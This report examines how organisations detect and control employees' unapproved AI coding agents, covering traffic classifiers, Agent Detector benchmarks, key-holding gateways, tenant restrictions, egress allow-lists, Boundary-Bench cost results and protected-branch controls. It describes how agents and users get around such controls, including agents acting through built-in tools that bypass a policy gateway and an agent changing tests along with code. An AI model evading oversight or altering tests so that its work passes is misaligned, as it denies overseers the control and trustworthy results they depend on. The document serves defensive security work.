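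These results overstate what an employer could achieve. Pouryousef and colleagues ran every model on their own server and gave their classifier a complete list of possible answers, which an employer looking for unapproved agents wouldn't have. The employer would also need a place to record the traffic and would have to retrain the classifier regularly. Even then, the classifier would give only a probability and wouldn't identify the program responsible.

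The same technique can reveal private facts about employees. Zhang and colleagues used people's choice of agents to guess which of 12 occupational groups they belonged to. For 49 real users, the right group was among the top three guesses 69.1 per cent of the time. An employer already knows its staff's jobs, but it might also infer an illness from someone's regular use of a medical agent.

### What device records show

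A software inventory lists the products installed on a computer, using traces in its registry and on its disk. It works wherever the computer is, but it can't list a script that has no installer, and it doesn't show whether anybody uses an installed tool.

Continuous records are better than periodic scans for finding agents that run only briefly. Windows can log each program that starts, each network connection and each lookup of a web address. An analyst could search these records for a program that looked up a model provider and then opened a command shell, which runs typed commands. Canale and Soulis think this search would catch agents that a periodic scan misses, but they didn't test it. The company would have to store and search a lot of data, and the records wouldn't include an agent's settings.

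Ordinary security records also leave out why an agent acted. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that collects this information from the session histories that Cursor, Cline and Claude Code save on each computer, copying users' prompts and agents' reasoning and tool calls every hour. The system runs on more than 7,200 machines and processes over 10,000 sessions a day. It has found hundreds of passwords and other credentials that staff had accidentally shared outside the company.

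A record of Claude Code opening a password file might look alarming until the analyst reads that the user asked it to. But Uber's method depends on the agent saving a history in a format the system can read, so it would probably miss a home-made script. Reading these histories is also far more intrusive than listing installed tools.

### Vendors' lists of agents

Security vendors have started to look for agents specifically. Microsoft says its Defender product can find more than 20 named agents on Windows and macOS, including some that run local models. For each agent, it can show who is using it, which tool servers it is connected to and whether it may act without asking for approval. Microsoft says the feature is for discovery and investigation and does not raise alerts about the agents it finds.

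Defender counts each combination of user, device and type of agent once. In Microsoft's example, Claude Code running in 15 project folders appears as one entry. This suits a company that wants to know who has which tools, but a person who opened an agent once and another who runs it all day could each appear as one entry. An entry for an approved harness also does not show that its requests go through the company's gateway.

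The fixed list is a bigger limitation, since an agent that an employee wrote last week won't be on it.

### Why behaviour alone isn't enough

Home-made agents leave few traces. On one Windows laptop, Canale and Soulis found six kinds of evidence of Claude Code, including its program files, settings and past activity. A short agent written in Python left only a connection to a model provider and the command shell it had opened.

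A detector might therefore look for any program that keeps an outside connection open and runs commands, but ordinary developer software does this too. Installing a JavaScript package, for example, can download files over an encrypted connection and run commands from them.

Canale and Soulis turn this into a general argument. They divide what a detector can observe about a program into its behaviour, *β*, and its identity, *ι*. Behaviour includes the processes the program starts and the timing of its connections. Identity includes the names of the program and of the service it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are "behavioural twins" if:

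*β*(*a*) = *β*(*b*), but *ι*(*a*) ≠ *ι*(*b*)

A detector that uses only *β* receives the same input from both programs, so it must give both the same answer. If *a* is an agent and *b* is an ordinary script, the detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script. One can make such a pair by pointing a copy of an agent's code at a public index of software packages instead of a model.

The argument is valid, but its practical importance depends on how many ordinary programs closely resemble agents. Canale and Soulis accept that a better detector might use finer details of behaviour. For example, a model's answer usually arrives as a stream of small pieces, and an agent may run its next command as soon as the answer ends. Few build tools are likely to show the same pattern. No one has tested such a detector on the bench described below.

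Knowing which service a program contacts isn't enough either, because a simple chat program may contact the same provider as an agent. Agent Detector, an open-source program built by Canale and Soulis, therefore treats a program as a probable agent if it contacts a model and has also opened a shell or similar tool. It uses their catalogue of model addresses and 39 tools to recognise models and products. It scans each computer every hour and doesn't read prompts or file contents.

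### How well Agent Detector worked

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one Windows laptop with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that weren't agents, and nine harmless workloads. The agents contacted real services with invalid keys and ran harmless commands, so no model took part. The harmless workloads were three behavioural twins, five ordinary developer tasks, and a script that had inherited a setting containing a model address.

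They ran the whole set five times with an ordinary user's rights and compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods. The first looked for known program names. The second flagged programming-language runtimes, such as Python, that had an encrypted outside connection and had opened a shell. The third applied the same behavioural test to every program. The results below use the majority outcome of the five runs. Precision is the share of alerts that were correct.

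| Method | Agents found, of 12 | False alarms, of 9 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Behaviour of language runtimes | 9 | 4 | 0.69 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 |

Both behavioural rules raised false alarms for all three twins and for the installation of a JavaScript package. They missed an agent that used a local model and another that controlled a browser instead of a shell. Agent Detector also reported all three AI components, but the precision figures exclude those reports.

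The two behavioural scores depend heavily on the choice of harmless programs. Without the three twins, which Canale and Soulis built to defeat such rules, precision would have been 0.90 and 0.91. On a real developer's computer, precision could be much lower because harmless programs far outnumber agents. On the test laptop, the broader rule also flagged the VS Code editor and the Windows desktop.

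Agent Detector's perfect score needs similar caution. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its precision runs from 0.74 to 1.00 and overlaps the intervals for both behavioural rules. It raised no false alarms on the nine harmless workloads, but even if those were a random sample of ordinary software, its true false-alarm rate could still be about one in three.

Canale and Soulis also corrected the detector using the same cases they scored it on. An early version wrongly flagged the script with the inherited setting. The next version missed all four agents whose providers shared servers with unrelated websites. The final version fixed both problems, but its results on those cases no longer show how well it would work on other software.

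The scoring was also generous because it treated an agent as found if an alert showed that a program had contacted a model, although such contact doesn't show that the program can act. Only ten of the 12 agents triggered the rule for a probable agent.

### Why the timing of a scan matters

Agent Detector first scanned each synthetic agent within seconds of its start, when the evidence was freshest. In normal use, its hourly scan could come at any point in a session.

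The delay matters most when a provider uses a content-delivery network, a set of servers shared by many websites. The address of a shared server doesn't identify the provider, so the detector relies on the computer's temporary record of recent name lookups. Canale and Soulis kept agents connected to four such providers for six minutes, and the detector couldn't identify any of the connections after 295 seconds. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent that kept one connection open. This problem doesn't affect Anthropic's service, because Anthropic publishes a range of addresses used only for its models.

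Many agents also connect only now and then. When Canale and Soulis scanned one such agent 40 times at random intervals, the detector reported it 15 times. In the main tests, which scanned at regular intervals, the detector had found this agent in three of five runs with ordinary rights and in none of five with administrator rights. These results were inconsistent because the scans kept falling at nearly the same point in the agent's cycle.

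Repeated scans help if people use the agent often. If somebody runs it for an hour every working day, and each hourly scan independently has the same chance of finding it, the detector would miss it all week in only about one five-day week in ten. But that agent used Anthropic's dedicated addresses. If the provider used shared servers, the detector would also have to catch one of the agent's short-lived shells, which it did in only four of the 40 scans. At that rate, it would miss the agent all week in about six weeks in ten.

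These gaps come from several kinds of missing evidence, and a more frequent scan would fix only some of them.

| What is missing | Where the organisation might look instead |
|---|---|
| A running program at the time of the scan | Continuous device records |
| The identity of the model service | Network records, or a better catalogue |
| Access to a separate environment on the same computer | Records from inside that environment |
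| Any activity on the computer, because the agent runs in the cloud | Records from the cloud provider |
| Company software on the device | Records from the company systems it connects to |

The catalogue also needs constant maintenance. In a check against nine expected results on the test laptop, an early version reported a Copilot command-line agent that wasn't there, because another Copilot product had started using the same folder. With administrator rights, the final version found two running background services, which can run when nobody is using them. A fleet report that called these "active agents" would overstate how many people were working with AI.

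### How quickly unapproved tools might multiply

Canale and Soulis argue that detection will become more important because agents can create unapproved tools of their own, such as scripts, automated jobs and tool servers. Some of these may also be agents and create more. Their model follows the stock of such artifacts from one month to the next:

next month's stock = (1 − *d* + *r*) × this month's stock + *c* × number of agent users

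Here *d* is the share of artifacts that disappear each month because someone removes them or people stop using them, and *c* is the number of artifacts each agent user creates per month. The rate *r* is the number of new artifacts that existing ones create without a person, divided by the number of existing artifacts. It combines the share of artifacts that are agents with how fast each agent creates other artifacts.

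If every employee eventually uses an unapproved agent, the stock stops growing when disappearances balance creation. The number of artifacts per employee is then *c*/(*d* − *r*). With the values that Canale and Soulis chose as an illustration, this gives:

0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 10

If only 5 per cent disappeared each month, *r* would exceed *d* and the stock would eventually grow by about 5 per cent a month, doubling roughly every 14 months. This is the basis for their claim that shadow IT could grow exponentially.

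Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of how fast agentic artifacts create others without a person involved, and *r* depends mainly on that rate. The results below, for *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.15, show that small changes in *r* make a large difference.

| Value of *r* | Artifacts per employee in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.14 | 50 |
| 0.15 or more | No limit |

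Nobody knows which row is closest to a real company. The total also depends on how long artifacts last, and many scripts that agents write may be useful for only an afternoon. If half of all artifacts disappeared each month without any detection, the illustrative total would fall from 10 to 1.25 per employee. The model also counts a harmless script that renames files in the same way as an agent with access to customer records.

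Canale and Soulis present the model as an explanation of which quantities matter, and it is useful for that. It shows why detection helps, since a company can't deliberately remove a tool it hasn't found. It doesn't show that unapproved agents are multiplying now. In their example, raising the removal rate still leaves ten times as many artifacts as they assume for older shadow IT, so they think a company would also have to reduce the number of artifacts people create.

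### Informing, blocking or watching silently

Once an organisation finds an unapproved agent, it can notify the user, block the agent or only record it. Agent Detector notifies the user by opening a window that lists the tools it found and links to the company's AI policy. The user has to tick a box to continue, and the window reappears at every scan while the agent is still there.

Canale and Soulis prefer this because a well-meaning user may only need to learn the rule. A notice can also point users to an approved alternative when they need one. But the study didn't test whether anyone changed tools after reading the notice. Canale and Soulis recognise that someone who saw the same window eight times a day might soon tick the box without reading. The saved acknowledgement shows only that something running under the user's account recorded a response, not that a person read the policy.

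Blocking is the stronger choice for a tool that a company wants nobody to run. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that customers in a preview programme could find OpenClaw on Windows devices and block common ways of running it. According to Microsoft's instructions, the block can take between 15 minutes and eight hours to reach a device. Canale and Soulis report that by November the instructions page listed several more agents, but administrators could still block only one.

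They argue that blocking too early pushes people towards tools the company can't see. A block, like a ban, may still be worthwhile even if some use moves out of sight. Blocking also needs accurate detection. A false alarm that only adds a line to a report takes an analyst a few minutes to deal with, but one that stops a developer's build tool can hold up the developer for a morning.

Silent discovery scans for agents without interrupting employees. Microsoft's deployment guidance, which Canale and Soulis quote, says of its scans that "end users are not notified or affected". This gives the company a more natural picture of what people use, but employees who don't know the policy learn nothing from it. Canale and Soulis recommend a silent trial before showing any notices, so that a company can find false alarms. An employer can announce the monitoring in advance and still run the scans silently.

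### Privacy and the law on monitoring staff

Even a detector that reads no prompts collects personal information. Hourly records of an agent's activity show when its user works with AI. Leaving out the user's name doesn't help much if only one person uses the laptop. A company therefore has to decide how long to keep the records and who may search them.

Canale and Soulis discuss European and French law, which they consider among the strictest. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an employer needs a legal basis for this monitoring. They think this would usually be the employer's legitimate interest in securing its systems, although public authorities can't rely on that for their official tasks. Consent is a poor basis because employees are rarely free to refuse their employer. Ticking the box in Agent Detector's notice therefore confirms that the user was informed, but doesn't count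 as permission to monitor.

The GDPR also requires employers to tell staff what data they collect and to collect no more than they need. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, the employer must first assess whether it is necessary and proportionate. Canale and Soulis advise organisations to assume that a program that scans every laptop hourly needs this assessment.

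French law also bars employers from using a device to collect personal information about employees without telling them beforehand. A company with at least 50 employees must consult its works council before introducing tools that can monitor staff. The French data protection authority generally regards permanent surveillance as excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would work. An employer in France that turned on silent discovery without telling anyone could therefore break the law, even if the software reported only product names.

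By this standard, a system like Uber's needs a stronger justification than one that only lists tools, because prompts can contain an employee's private questions as well as company data. Uber's system did find leaked credentials, which shows that reading content can improve security. An employer could intrude less by starting with tool names and collecting prompts only where there is a specific risk, such as an agent that can access customer data.

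The EU's AI Act gives employers another reason to inform staff. It originally required organisations that deploy AI to ensure their employees had sufficient AI literacy, but an amendment in July 2026 requires them only to support its development. Canale and Soulis think a notice could help meet that duty but doubt it would be enough by itself. They also leave open whether an employer counts as the deployer of a tool that an employee uses without permission.

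## Can credentials, networks or managed devices force use of the approved route?

On a company-managed computer, credentials, network rules and device restrictions can together make the approved route the only one that works for most staff. None is enough alone, and even together they do little to stop someone from using a personal account on a personal laptop.

A company can keep the model provider's key on its gateway, so that nobody can use the company's account any other way. It can limit which outside services people can reach from its network and which accounts they can use there. It can also restrict what people install and change on their computers. The table shows what each method does if set up correctly and used alone.

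| | Key kept on the gateway | Network rules | Locked-down device |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model address | The company's account doesn't work there | Blocked unless the address is on the list | Blocked only in harnesses with a protected setting for it |
| Local model | No effect | Can block the download and the agent's outside tools | Can block installation |
| Another editor or agent | Needs the gateway to use the company's account | The same rules apply | Can block installation |
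| Cooperative user | Has no provider key to leak | Gets an error after a mistake | Can't loosen the settings by accident |
| User who wants convenience or doesn't know the rule | Stopped, unless they have a personal account | Mostly stopped on the company network | Mostly stopped |
| Determined user with administrator rights | Can use a personal account | Has to find another network | Can undo the restrictions |
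| User with their own laptop | Can use a personal account | Unaffected on a home network | Unaffected |

### Keeping the provider's key on the gateway

Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude apps gateway for Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud* (2026) describes how companies used to run Claude Code on those platforms. They had to give each developer a cloud credential, which the developer could presumably also use in other programs. The gateway, which the company runs itself, replaces those credentials as follows:

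1. The company stores its provider key on a server inside its own network.
2. The developer signs in with a work account through the company's identity provider, the service that manages staff logins.
3. The gateway gives the developer's computer a token that expires after an hour by default.
4. Claude Code sends its requests to the gateway with this token. The gateway checks the token, confirms that the developer's group may use the requested model, and forwards the request under the company's key.

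Because developers never receive the key, they can't take it to another address or harness. If the company disables someone's work account, the next renewal of the token fails and access soon ends. For identity providers that don't support silent renewal, Anthropic suggests sessions of 8 or 12 hours, which saves developers from signing in every hour but lets a former employee keep access for longer. Administrators can't cancel a single session early. To end sessions immediately, they have to replace the secret the gateway uses to sign tokens, which signs everybody out.

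The token identifies a developer, but Anthropic warns that the gateway can't verify which program is using the token. A developer's own script could therefore use the same sign-in. The gateway would still record the script's requests and enforce the list of models, but Claude Code's permission rules wouldn't apply.

When administrators use device settings to require the gateway sign-in, Claude Code stops using any key or Claude login left on the machine. Other programs don't read that setting, so a key that somebody copied earlier keeps working in them until the company revokes it.

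A developer with a private credential can still bypass the gateway and contact the provider directly. Anthropic acknowledges this and advises companies to block direct connections to its model service on their networks. The block also stops Claude Code from checking a site's safety with Anthropic, which it does from the developer's machine before fetching a web page. Anthropic's solution is to turn the check off, so companies lose that safeguard when they block direct connections.

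Anthropic charges no licence fee for the gateway, but a company that uses it has to run and patch a server and a database. The company may also lose some features. Anthropic suggests its Enterprise plan instead for companies that want Claude Code on the web or on phones.

### What aiAuthZ adds for tools

Keeping the provider's key on a gateway protects only access to the model. An agent may also hold passwords for email, databases and code repositories. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent and decides whether to allow each tool call. It verifies who sent the latest instruction, and checks whether that person's role permits the tool and whether details such as a payment's recipient are on an approved list.

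In tests with two agent programs, the model carried out sensitive actions through the agent's built-in shell, file and web tools without going through the gateway. This happened because the built-in tools were still on, not because anyone had tried to avoid the gateway. Kodathala proposes three remedies, listed here from weakest to strongest as the paper ranks them. The last column is an assessment of the gaps each one leaves.

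| Remedy | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration check | A program reads the agent's settings and reports a failure if built-in tools overlap with the gateway's | Changes made after the check |
| Locked network | The agent runs on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, without access to the host computer's files | Agents that people run elsewhere |
| Credential broker | Passwords and keys stay on the gateway, which adds them to a call only after approving it | Actions that need no password or key |

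The ranking puts the broker first because an agent that gets around the gateway can't reach any secrets. That makes sense for a company database, which the agent can't open without a password, but less sense for files on a laptop, because deleting a folder or sending source code to an outside site needs no company password. The locked network is the stronger remedy for those actions, so a company with both kinds of risk would need both the broker and the locked network.

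The experiments mostly concern calls that reach the gateway. The gateway blocked every dangerous call that 15 models attempted across eight attack scenarios, which was expected because the policy forbade the tools those attacks needed. The configuration check correctly passed a locked-down installation and failed one with overlapping tools. Kodathala assumes an attacker who plants misleading text for the model to read, and the experiments don't test whether the remedies would hold against an employee who prefers another tool.

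Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, so the delay is negligible, but the rules can stop an agent from finishing its task. In a banking test without any attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 100 to 80 per cent for both models because the list of approved payees blocked a single legitimate payment to someone new. The test was evidently very small, since one payment caused the whole drop, but any company that uses such a list will have to deal with new payees.

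### Refusing every address that isn't on a list

Default-deny egress means the network blocks all outgoing connections except those on an approved list. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) built a strict version for testing coding agents. A firewall forces the agent's traffic through a proxy, an intermediary server that the agent can't reconfigure. The proxy refuses connections to any domain that isn't on its list. It also checks the IP address behind each domain name, so an approved name can't lead to a forbidden part of the network.

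This works well against a new model address, whichever harness uses it, because the network blocks even a relay that nobody in the company has heard of.

Davidovich and colleagues used a list of 205 allowed domains, adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web, and it included addresses that serve models. A company that adopted a ready-made developer list like this could leave several model providers reachable. It would have to remove them all to force traffic through its gateway.

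A list of approved domains also only loosely limits what people and agents can obtain. The standard solutions to the test tasks needed 30 outside domains, and only nine were on the list. The absence of the other 21 was enough on its own to make only one task impossible, because the agent could find equivalent material on an approved site. Developers will welcome that flexibility, but a security team can't rely on the list to show everything that enters or leaves the company.

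Network rules also leave many local actions alone. In the guardscope runs, blocking direct network access stopped only two more of the 15 actions.

An allow-list inside a program offers weaker protection than a firewall. Anthropic's gateway can send the Claude desktop app a list of permitted sites, which the app passes to the agent sessions it starts. Anthropic warns that on machines that run only the desktop app, those sessions do not apply the list, and give no alert, unless administrators turn on a particular setting.

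Some providers make filtering easier. GitHub gives its Copilot plans separate hostnames, so a firewall can allow the company's plan and block personal ones. This method covers the editor extensions, the command-line agent and GitHub's phone apps, and doesn't require the company to decrypt any traffic.

### Admitting only the company's accounts

Most providers serve company and personal accounts from the same address. Google's *Block access to consumer accounts* explains that an ordinary web filter can't separate them for this reason. Tenant restrictions solve the problem with the provider's help. A tenant is one customer's organisation within a shared service, and the restriction works as follows:

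1. The company installs its own security certificate on each computer, so that the computer trusts the company's proxy to stand in for outside websites.
2. The network sends traffic for the provider through the proxy, which decrypts it.
3. The proxy adds a marker that lists the permitted organisations, then encrypts the request again and sends it on.
4. The provider compares the user's account with the list and refuses the request if the account belongs to another organisation.

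The proxy has to decrypt the request to insert the marker. It must also replace any marker already there, as Google Cloud's *Configure organization restrictions* points out, because users could otherwise supply their own list.

Each provider runs its own version, with different coverage. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes the broadest coverage for agents, because it includes programs that use API keys. Under OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise*, administrators mark only requests to the ChatGPT website. GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions now supports multiple enterprises* (2025) extends a similar control to as many as 20 company organisations. Google Cloud's long list of supported services includes its Vertex AI platform but not the separate Gemini API for developers.

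| Service | What the restriction covers | What needs another control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Website, apps, API keys and login tokens | Claude models on other companies' cloud platforms |
| ChatGPT | Website, and apps on managed devices | Use without an account, and OpenAI's developer API |
| Google accounts | Services that require sign-in | Services that people can use without signing in |
| Google Cloud | Vertex AI and other listed services | Gemini's developer API |
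| GitHub | Website, API and code transfers | Copilot, through its separate addresses |

A company whose staff use several of these services needs a marker for each, and the markers have no effect on providers that don't support tenant restrictions. Tenant restrictions therefore work best alongside default-deny egress, which blocks providers that aren't on the approved list. The markers then stop staff from using personal accounts with the approved providers.

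### When the marker is wrong or missing

A mistake in the marker can quietly remove the restriction. According to Google's *Control Network Access to Gemini Code Assist with User Domain Restrictions*, the coding assistant applies no restriction if the marker contains no valid domain, so one misspelt company name could let every personal account in. Anthropic and OpenAI reject requests with a malformed marker. Anthropic says in its documentation for government customers that it does this so that a badly configured proxy fails visibly. But a request with no marker goes through unrestricted.

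Another weakness of Google's guide for Gemini Code Assist is that it has users point the editor at the proxy in their own settings. If nothing else sends traffic there, this depends on the user's cooperation, so the company also has to block the direct route. The guide also offers an option to ignore certificate errors. This might stop the error messages, but it would make it easier for an unknown intermediary, and not just the company's proxy, to impersonate the service. Installing the proxy's certificate properly is much safer.

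Some apps, including ChatGPT's desktop and phone apps, accept only certain certificates to guard against interception, so they can reject a company's certificate even when it is properly installed. OpenAI says companies can add their own through device-management software, so the restriction works in those apps only on managed devices. A company can instead block the apps entirely, but then staff with company accounts can't use them either.

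Decryption also gives the proxy access to everything in the decrypted traffic, including private conversations that would need protection under the privacy laws discussed earlier. Administrators can reduce the intrusion by decrypting traffic only for the AI services they need to restrict.

### Laptops on other networks

An office proxy can only mark traffic that passes through it. Anthropic says ordinary sign-in still works on unmanaged networks, so an employee who takes a laptop home could use a personal Claude account there.

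The company can require laptops to send their traffic through its network wherever they are, or it can add the marker on the device. dope.security's *Blocking Personal Claude Accounts* advertises software that adds the marker even when the laptop is at home or on a mobile hotspot. Microsoft documents a policy for its Edge browser that adds Google's marker, but this won't affect a coding agent in a terminal. These methods all require the company to manage the device.

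There is a reverse control for company accounts. OpenAI's *IP allowlisting for ChatGPT* describes how a company workspace can refuse any request from outside a list of network addresses, even if the user has valid credentials. Used together with tenant restrictions, it gives the following result:

| | On the company network | On another network |
|---|---|---|
| Company account | Works | The address list blocks it |
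| Personal account | Tenant restrictions block it | Neither control applies |

The last cell is the serious gap. Someone at home with a personal account uses neither the company's network nor its account, so neither control applies. Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise* describes a small remedy for data in connected services, a setting that stops outside Claude accounts from connecting services such as Gmail and Slack with a company email address. It won't help if the employee has already copied the files to the personal laptop.

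The address list also inconveniences cooperative users. An employee who is traveling has to connect to the company network before the approved account will work, and if that connection is unreliable, a personal account is easier to use.

### Locking the device

An agent that runs with its user's rights can change whatever the user can, so removing the user's administrator rights also removes the agent's. This protects settings files and can stop the user from disabling security software or the program that sends traffic to the company's proxy.

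Some rules can fail even when the settings file that contains them is protected. Anthropic notes that a Claude Code rule against a particular command is matched against the command's text, so it may miss the same program when the agent calls it in another form. To limit network access, Anthropic recommends a sandbox rule that doesn't depend on the text.

A stricter measure allows only listed programs to run. Before a program starts, the operating system checks its publisher's signature, digital fingerprint or location against the list. This can stop an employee from opening an unapproved editor or running a local model. It suits an accounts department, where people use much the same programs every day.

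An allowlist of approved programs suits developers much less. They build new programs constantly, and many need a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which runs any script they write. If Python is on the list, a developer can run a home-made agent inside an approved program. Removing Python would stop that agent, but it would also stop much of the team's legitimate work.

The company can also move the work to remote computers that it runs. The employee's laptop shows the screen or the editor, while the code, the agent and its tools stay on the remote computer. The company configures that computer, gives the user no administrator rights and makes the gateway its only outbound network connection. Kodathala's locked network is a small version of this design.

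Remote machines also help when employees use personal laptops, because the company doesn't have to control the laptop. An employee could still run a local model on it, but the model would have no company files to work on unless the remote system let the employee copy them out. The company has to pay for the remote machines, and staff can't work without a connection.

A middle option is to create a protected work area on the employee's computer. Venn, which sells one, describes how to make a company Claude account work only inside that area by listing the area's network addresses with Anthropic, which requires Claude's Enterprise plan. Like other address lists, this restricts the company's account but not personal accounts.

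### What restrictions cost in finished work

Security teams often set network and device rules without knowing how they will affect an agent's work. Davidovich and colleagues measured the effect with Boundary-Bench, software that adds restrictions to an existing set of 89 coding and system tasks. They tested 12 model-harness pairings under three policies and scored three runs of every task for each pairing and policy, for a total of 9,612 runs.

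The most permissive policy gave the agent full administrator rights and open internet access. The middle policy removed only the administrator rights. The strictest also limited network access to the 205 domains and made most system folders read-only.

All 12 agents solved fewer tasks and cost more under the strictest policy than under the most permissive one. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16 to 167 per cent. The table compares the agents with the smallest and largest cost increases. Its last row divides each agent's total cost by the number of tasks it solved.

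| | Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Success, permissive policy | 82.0% | 71.9% |
| Success, strictest policy | 74.9% | 53.9% |
| Cost of all 89 tasks, permissive to strictest | $46.20 to $123.49 | $13.28 to $15.41 |
| Cost per solved task, permissive to strictest | $0.63 to $1.85 | $0.21 to $0.32 |

Luna still cost much less per solved task, but under the strictest policy it left about 41 of the 89 tasks unsolved, compared with 22 for Grok. If developers have to finish those tasks by hand, their time will cost far more than the difference in model fees. A company that chose its agent based on an unrestricted test could easily choose the wrong one for its own network.

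The strictest policy made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82, average success was 72.5 per cent with no restrictions, 66.9 per cent without administrator rights and 65.1 per cent under the strictest policy. About three-quarters of the drop came from removing administrator rights. Many companies already deny their staff those rights, so for them the strictest policy adds a loss of under 2 percentage points on these 82 tasks.

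The agents rarely gave up. On those 82 tasks, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4 to 2.7 per cent, while the share that reached the time limit rose from 12.0 to 16.4 per cent. In a closer study of two tasks with Luna, the median cost roughly tripled on both, even though success held steady on one. Agents usually responded to a blocked step by building the missing tools from source code or finding substitute data. A company that tightens its rules may therefore also need to raise time and spending limits.

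A company can partly predict which tasks a policy will make harder for agents. On 50 tasks, the benchmark's standard solution still worked under the strictest policy, and the agents' success rate barely changed. On the 32 tasks where that solution failed but another was possible, the success rate fell from 70.3 to 54.5 per cent. A company could run its existing build scripts under a proposed policy before assigning agents the same work. If a script fails, an agent will probably struggle with that work too.

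The experiment may overstate how much the restrictions would hinder agents at a well-prepared company. The researchers didn't tell the agents about the restrictions, so the agents discovered each one when it blocked them. Runs that hit a network block averaged 10.5 refused network requests. Installing common tools in advance and telling the agent which sites it can use might prevent some of these refusals, although Boundary-Bench didn't test either measure.

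Boundary-Bench measured only how much the restrictions hindered agents, not how much security they provided. Even the strictest policy left files readable, so an agent could still have read a password and perhaps sent it to an approved site. The benchmark also had no human users, so it couldn't show how many developers would abandon an agent that had become slower and less reliable.

### One gateway as a single point of failure

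Moving every key to one gateway makes that gateway a valuable target. Anthropic warns that its gateway holds the provider credential and sends settings to every connected developer. Those settings can include commands that run on the developers' computers. An intruder who controlled the gateway would therefore have power comparable to that of someone who controlled the company's device-management system.

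Claude Code has some protection against this. It normally won't sign in to a gateway with a public internet address, and it asks developers to approve settings that run commands. But developers expect the company's gateway to send new settings, so many may approve a malicious change without reading it closely. The identity provider is another weak point, because the gateway accepts any identity that service confirms.

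Attackers have already targeted gateway software. Kodathala, citing the company Beam AI, reports that the malicious versions of LiteLLM mentioned earlier were downloaded about 47,000 times in the three hours they were available. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so the number of companies running a compromised gateway would have been far lower. Still, a company that had put all its keys behind LiteLLM to protect them could have lost them all at once.

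Keeping a separate key on every laptop isn't necessarily safer than using a shared gateway. Suppose 500 developers each have their own key, and each laptop has a 1 in 100 chance of leaking it in a year. The company should expect about five leaks a year, each exposing one developer's access. If a gateway has the same 1 in 100 chance of a break-in, the average is also five developers a year, but the company should expect one break-in about every 100 years, affecting all 500 at once. A well-run server should be harder to break into than a laptop, so the gateway probably lowers the average loss but makes the worst case much worse.

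A company can limit that worst case by running separate gateways for different teams, each with its own provider key and a low spending limit. It also has to install security updates promptly. Anthropic's gateway stays on the version the company chose until administrators replace it, so a fix that reaches developers' laptops automatically may not reach the server that holds the keys.

Sending all traffic through one gateway also makes outages more disruptive. If the database behind Anthropic's gateway fails, the gateway can still serve developers who have already signed in. But by default, every copy of it reports that it isn't ready, and a network that relies on those reports will stop sending it traffic. Administrators can set a grace period to keep sessions running, but the gateway won't enforce spending limits during that time unless they change the setting. If the company has also blocked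 every other route to a model, all its coding agents stop when the gateway does, and a developer with a deadline may switch to a phone's hotspot and a personal account.

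## Can the systems an agent acts on enforce the rules instead?

A company can enforce many rules through the systems its agents act on, even if nobody knows which agent sent a request. A code repository can reject an unreviewed change, a database can withhold another department's records, and a payment system can hold a large transfer until a manager approves it. Users can't bypass these resource-side controls by switching editor, model or address, because they still have to send the request to the system that applies the check.

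When an action has to go through a system that enforces the rules itself, the company keeps its coverage of that action even if people leave the approved route. But a control in that system does little about what happens on the laptop before the request, or to data after the system releases it.

### Moving the check closer to the resource

Security engineers had a similar problem with company networks long before coding agents. Companies used to guard the edge of the network and largely trust whoever was inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert et al., 2020), written for NIST, the American standards agency, describes the alternative, called zero trust. No one gets access just for being on the company's network or using a company laptop. A policy decision point decides whether to grant each request for access, and a policy enforcement point opens or closes the connection.

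Rose and colleagues use an airport to explain why the position of the check matters. Once passengers are through security, staff trust them all equally, and the checkpoint has no further control over them. Rose and colleagues recommend moving checks closer to the resource and keeping the trusted area behind each check as small as possible.

Zero trust also means granting access one session at a time, with only the permissions the task needs, and considering the device as well as the account. A database could block a personal laptop even if the employee signs in correctly. This helps when an employee works at home on their own computer, where network rules and managed settings don't apply, but it protects only the company's systems. NIST later worked with 24 collaborators to build example zero trust systems from commercially available technology, so companies don't have to invent the components.

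### A developer changes production code

Suppose a developer asks an unapproved agent, running on a local model, to change how an online shop calculates refunds. The agent edits a copy of the code on the developer's laptop and uploads the result under the developer's account. The company's gateway has no record of the session, and the approved agent's permission rules don't apply. But the change can't affect customers until it enters the repository's main branch, which the company uses to build its live service, and someone deploys it.

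| Control | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Protected branch | Changes sent straight to the main branch | Changes by people exempt from the rule |
| Automated tests | Changes that break something the tests cover | Faults that no test covers |
| Review by another person | Changes that nobody else has approved | Faults the reviewer overlooks |
| Short-lived, narrow permissions | Access to other systems, or access after the time limit | Harmful actions within the permission |

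GitHub's *About protected branches* explains how administrators can require a pull request, a proposed change that other people can inspect before it joins the main branch. GitHub then rejects direct uploads to that branch, whichever tool sent them. But by default, the rules don't apply to the repository's administrators. If the developer in the example has administrator rights, the agent's work could go live without review unless the company has extended the rules to administrators.

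The tests can run on a server the company controls, where the developer's choice of agent doesn't affect them. GitHub counts a skipped test as acceptable, though. By default, anyone who can write to the repository can also report a test's result, but administrators can choose to accept results only from a specific app. An agent might also change the tests along with the code, so it makes sense to require approval for such changes from whoever is responsible for the tests.

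GitHub can require someone other than the person who made the latest upload to approve the code. It can also cancel earlier approvals when the code changes. If neither rule is on, a colleague could approve a small correction and the agent could then add 500 lines.

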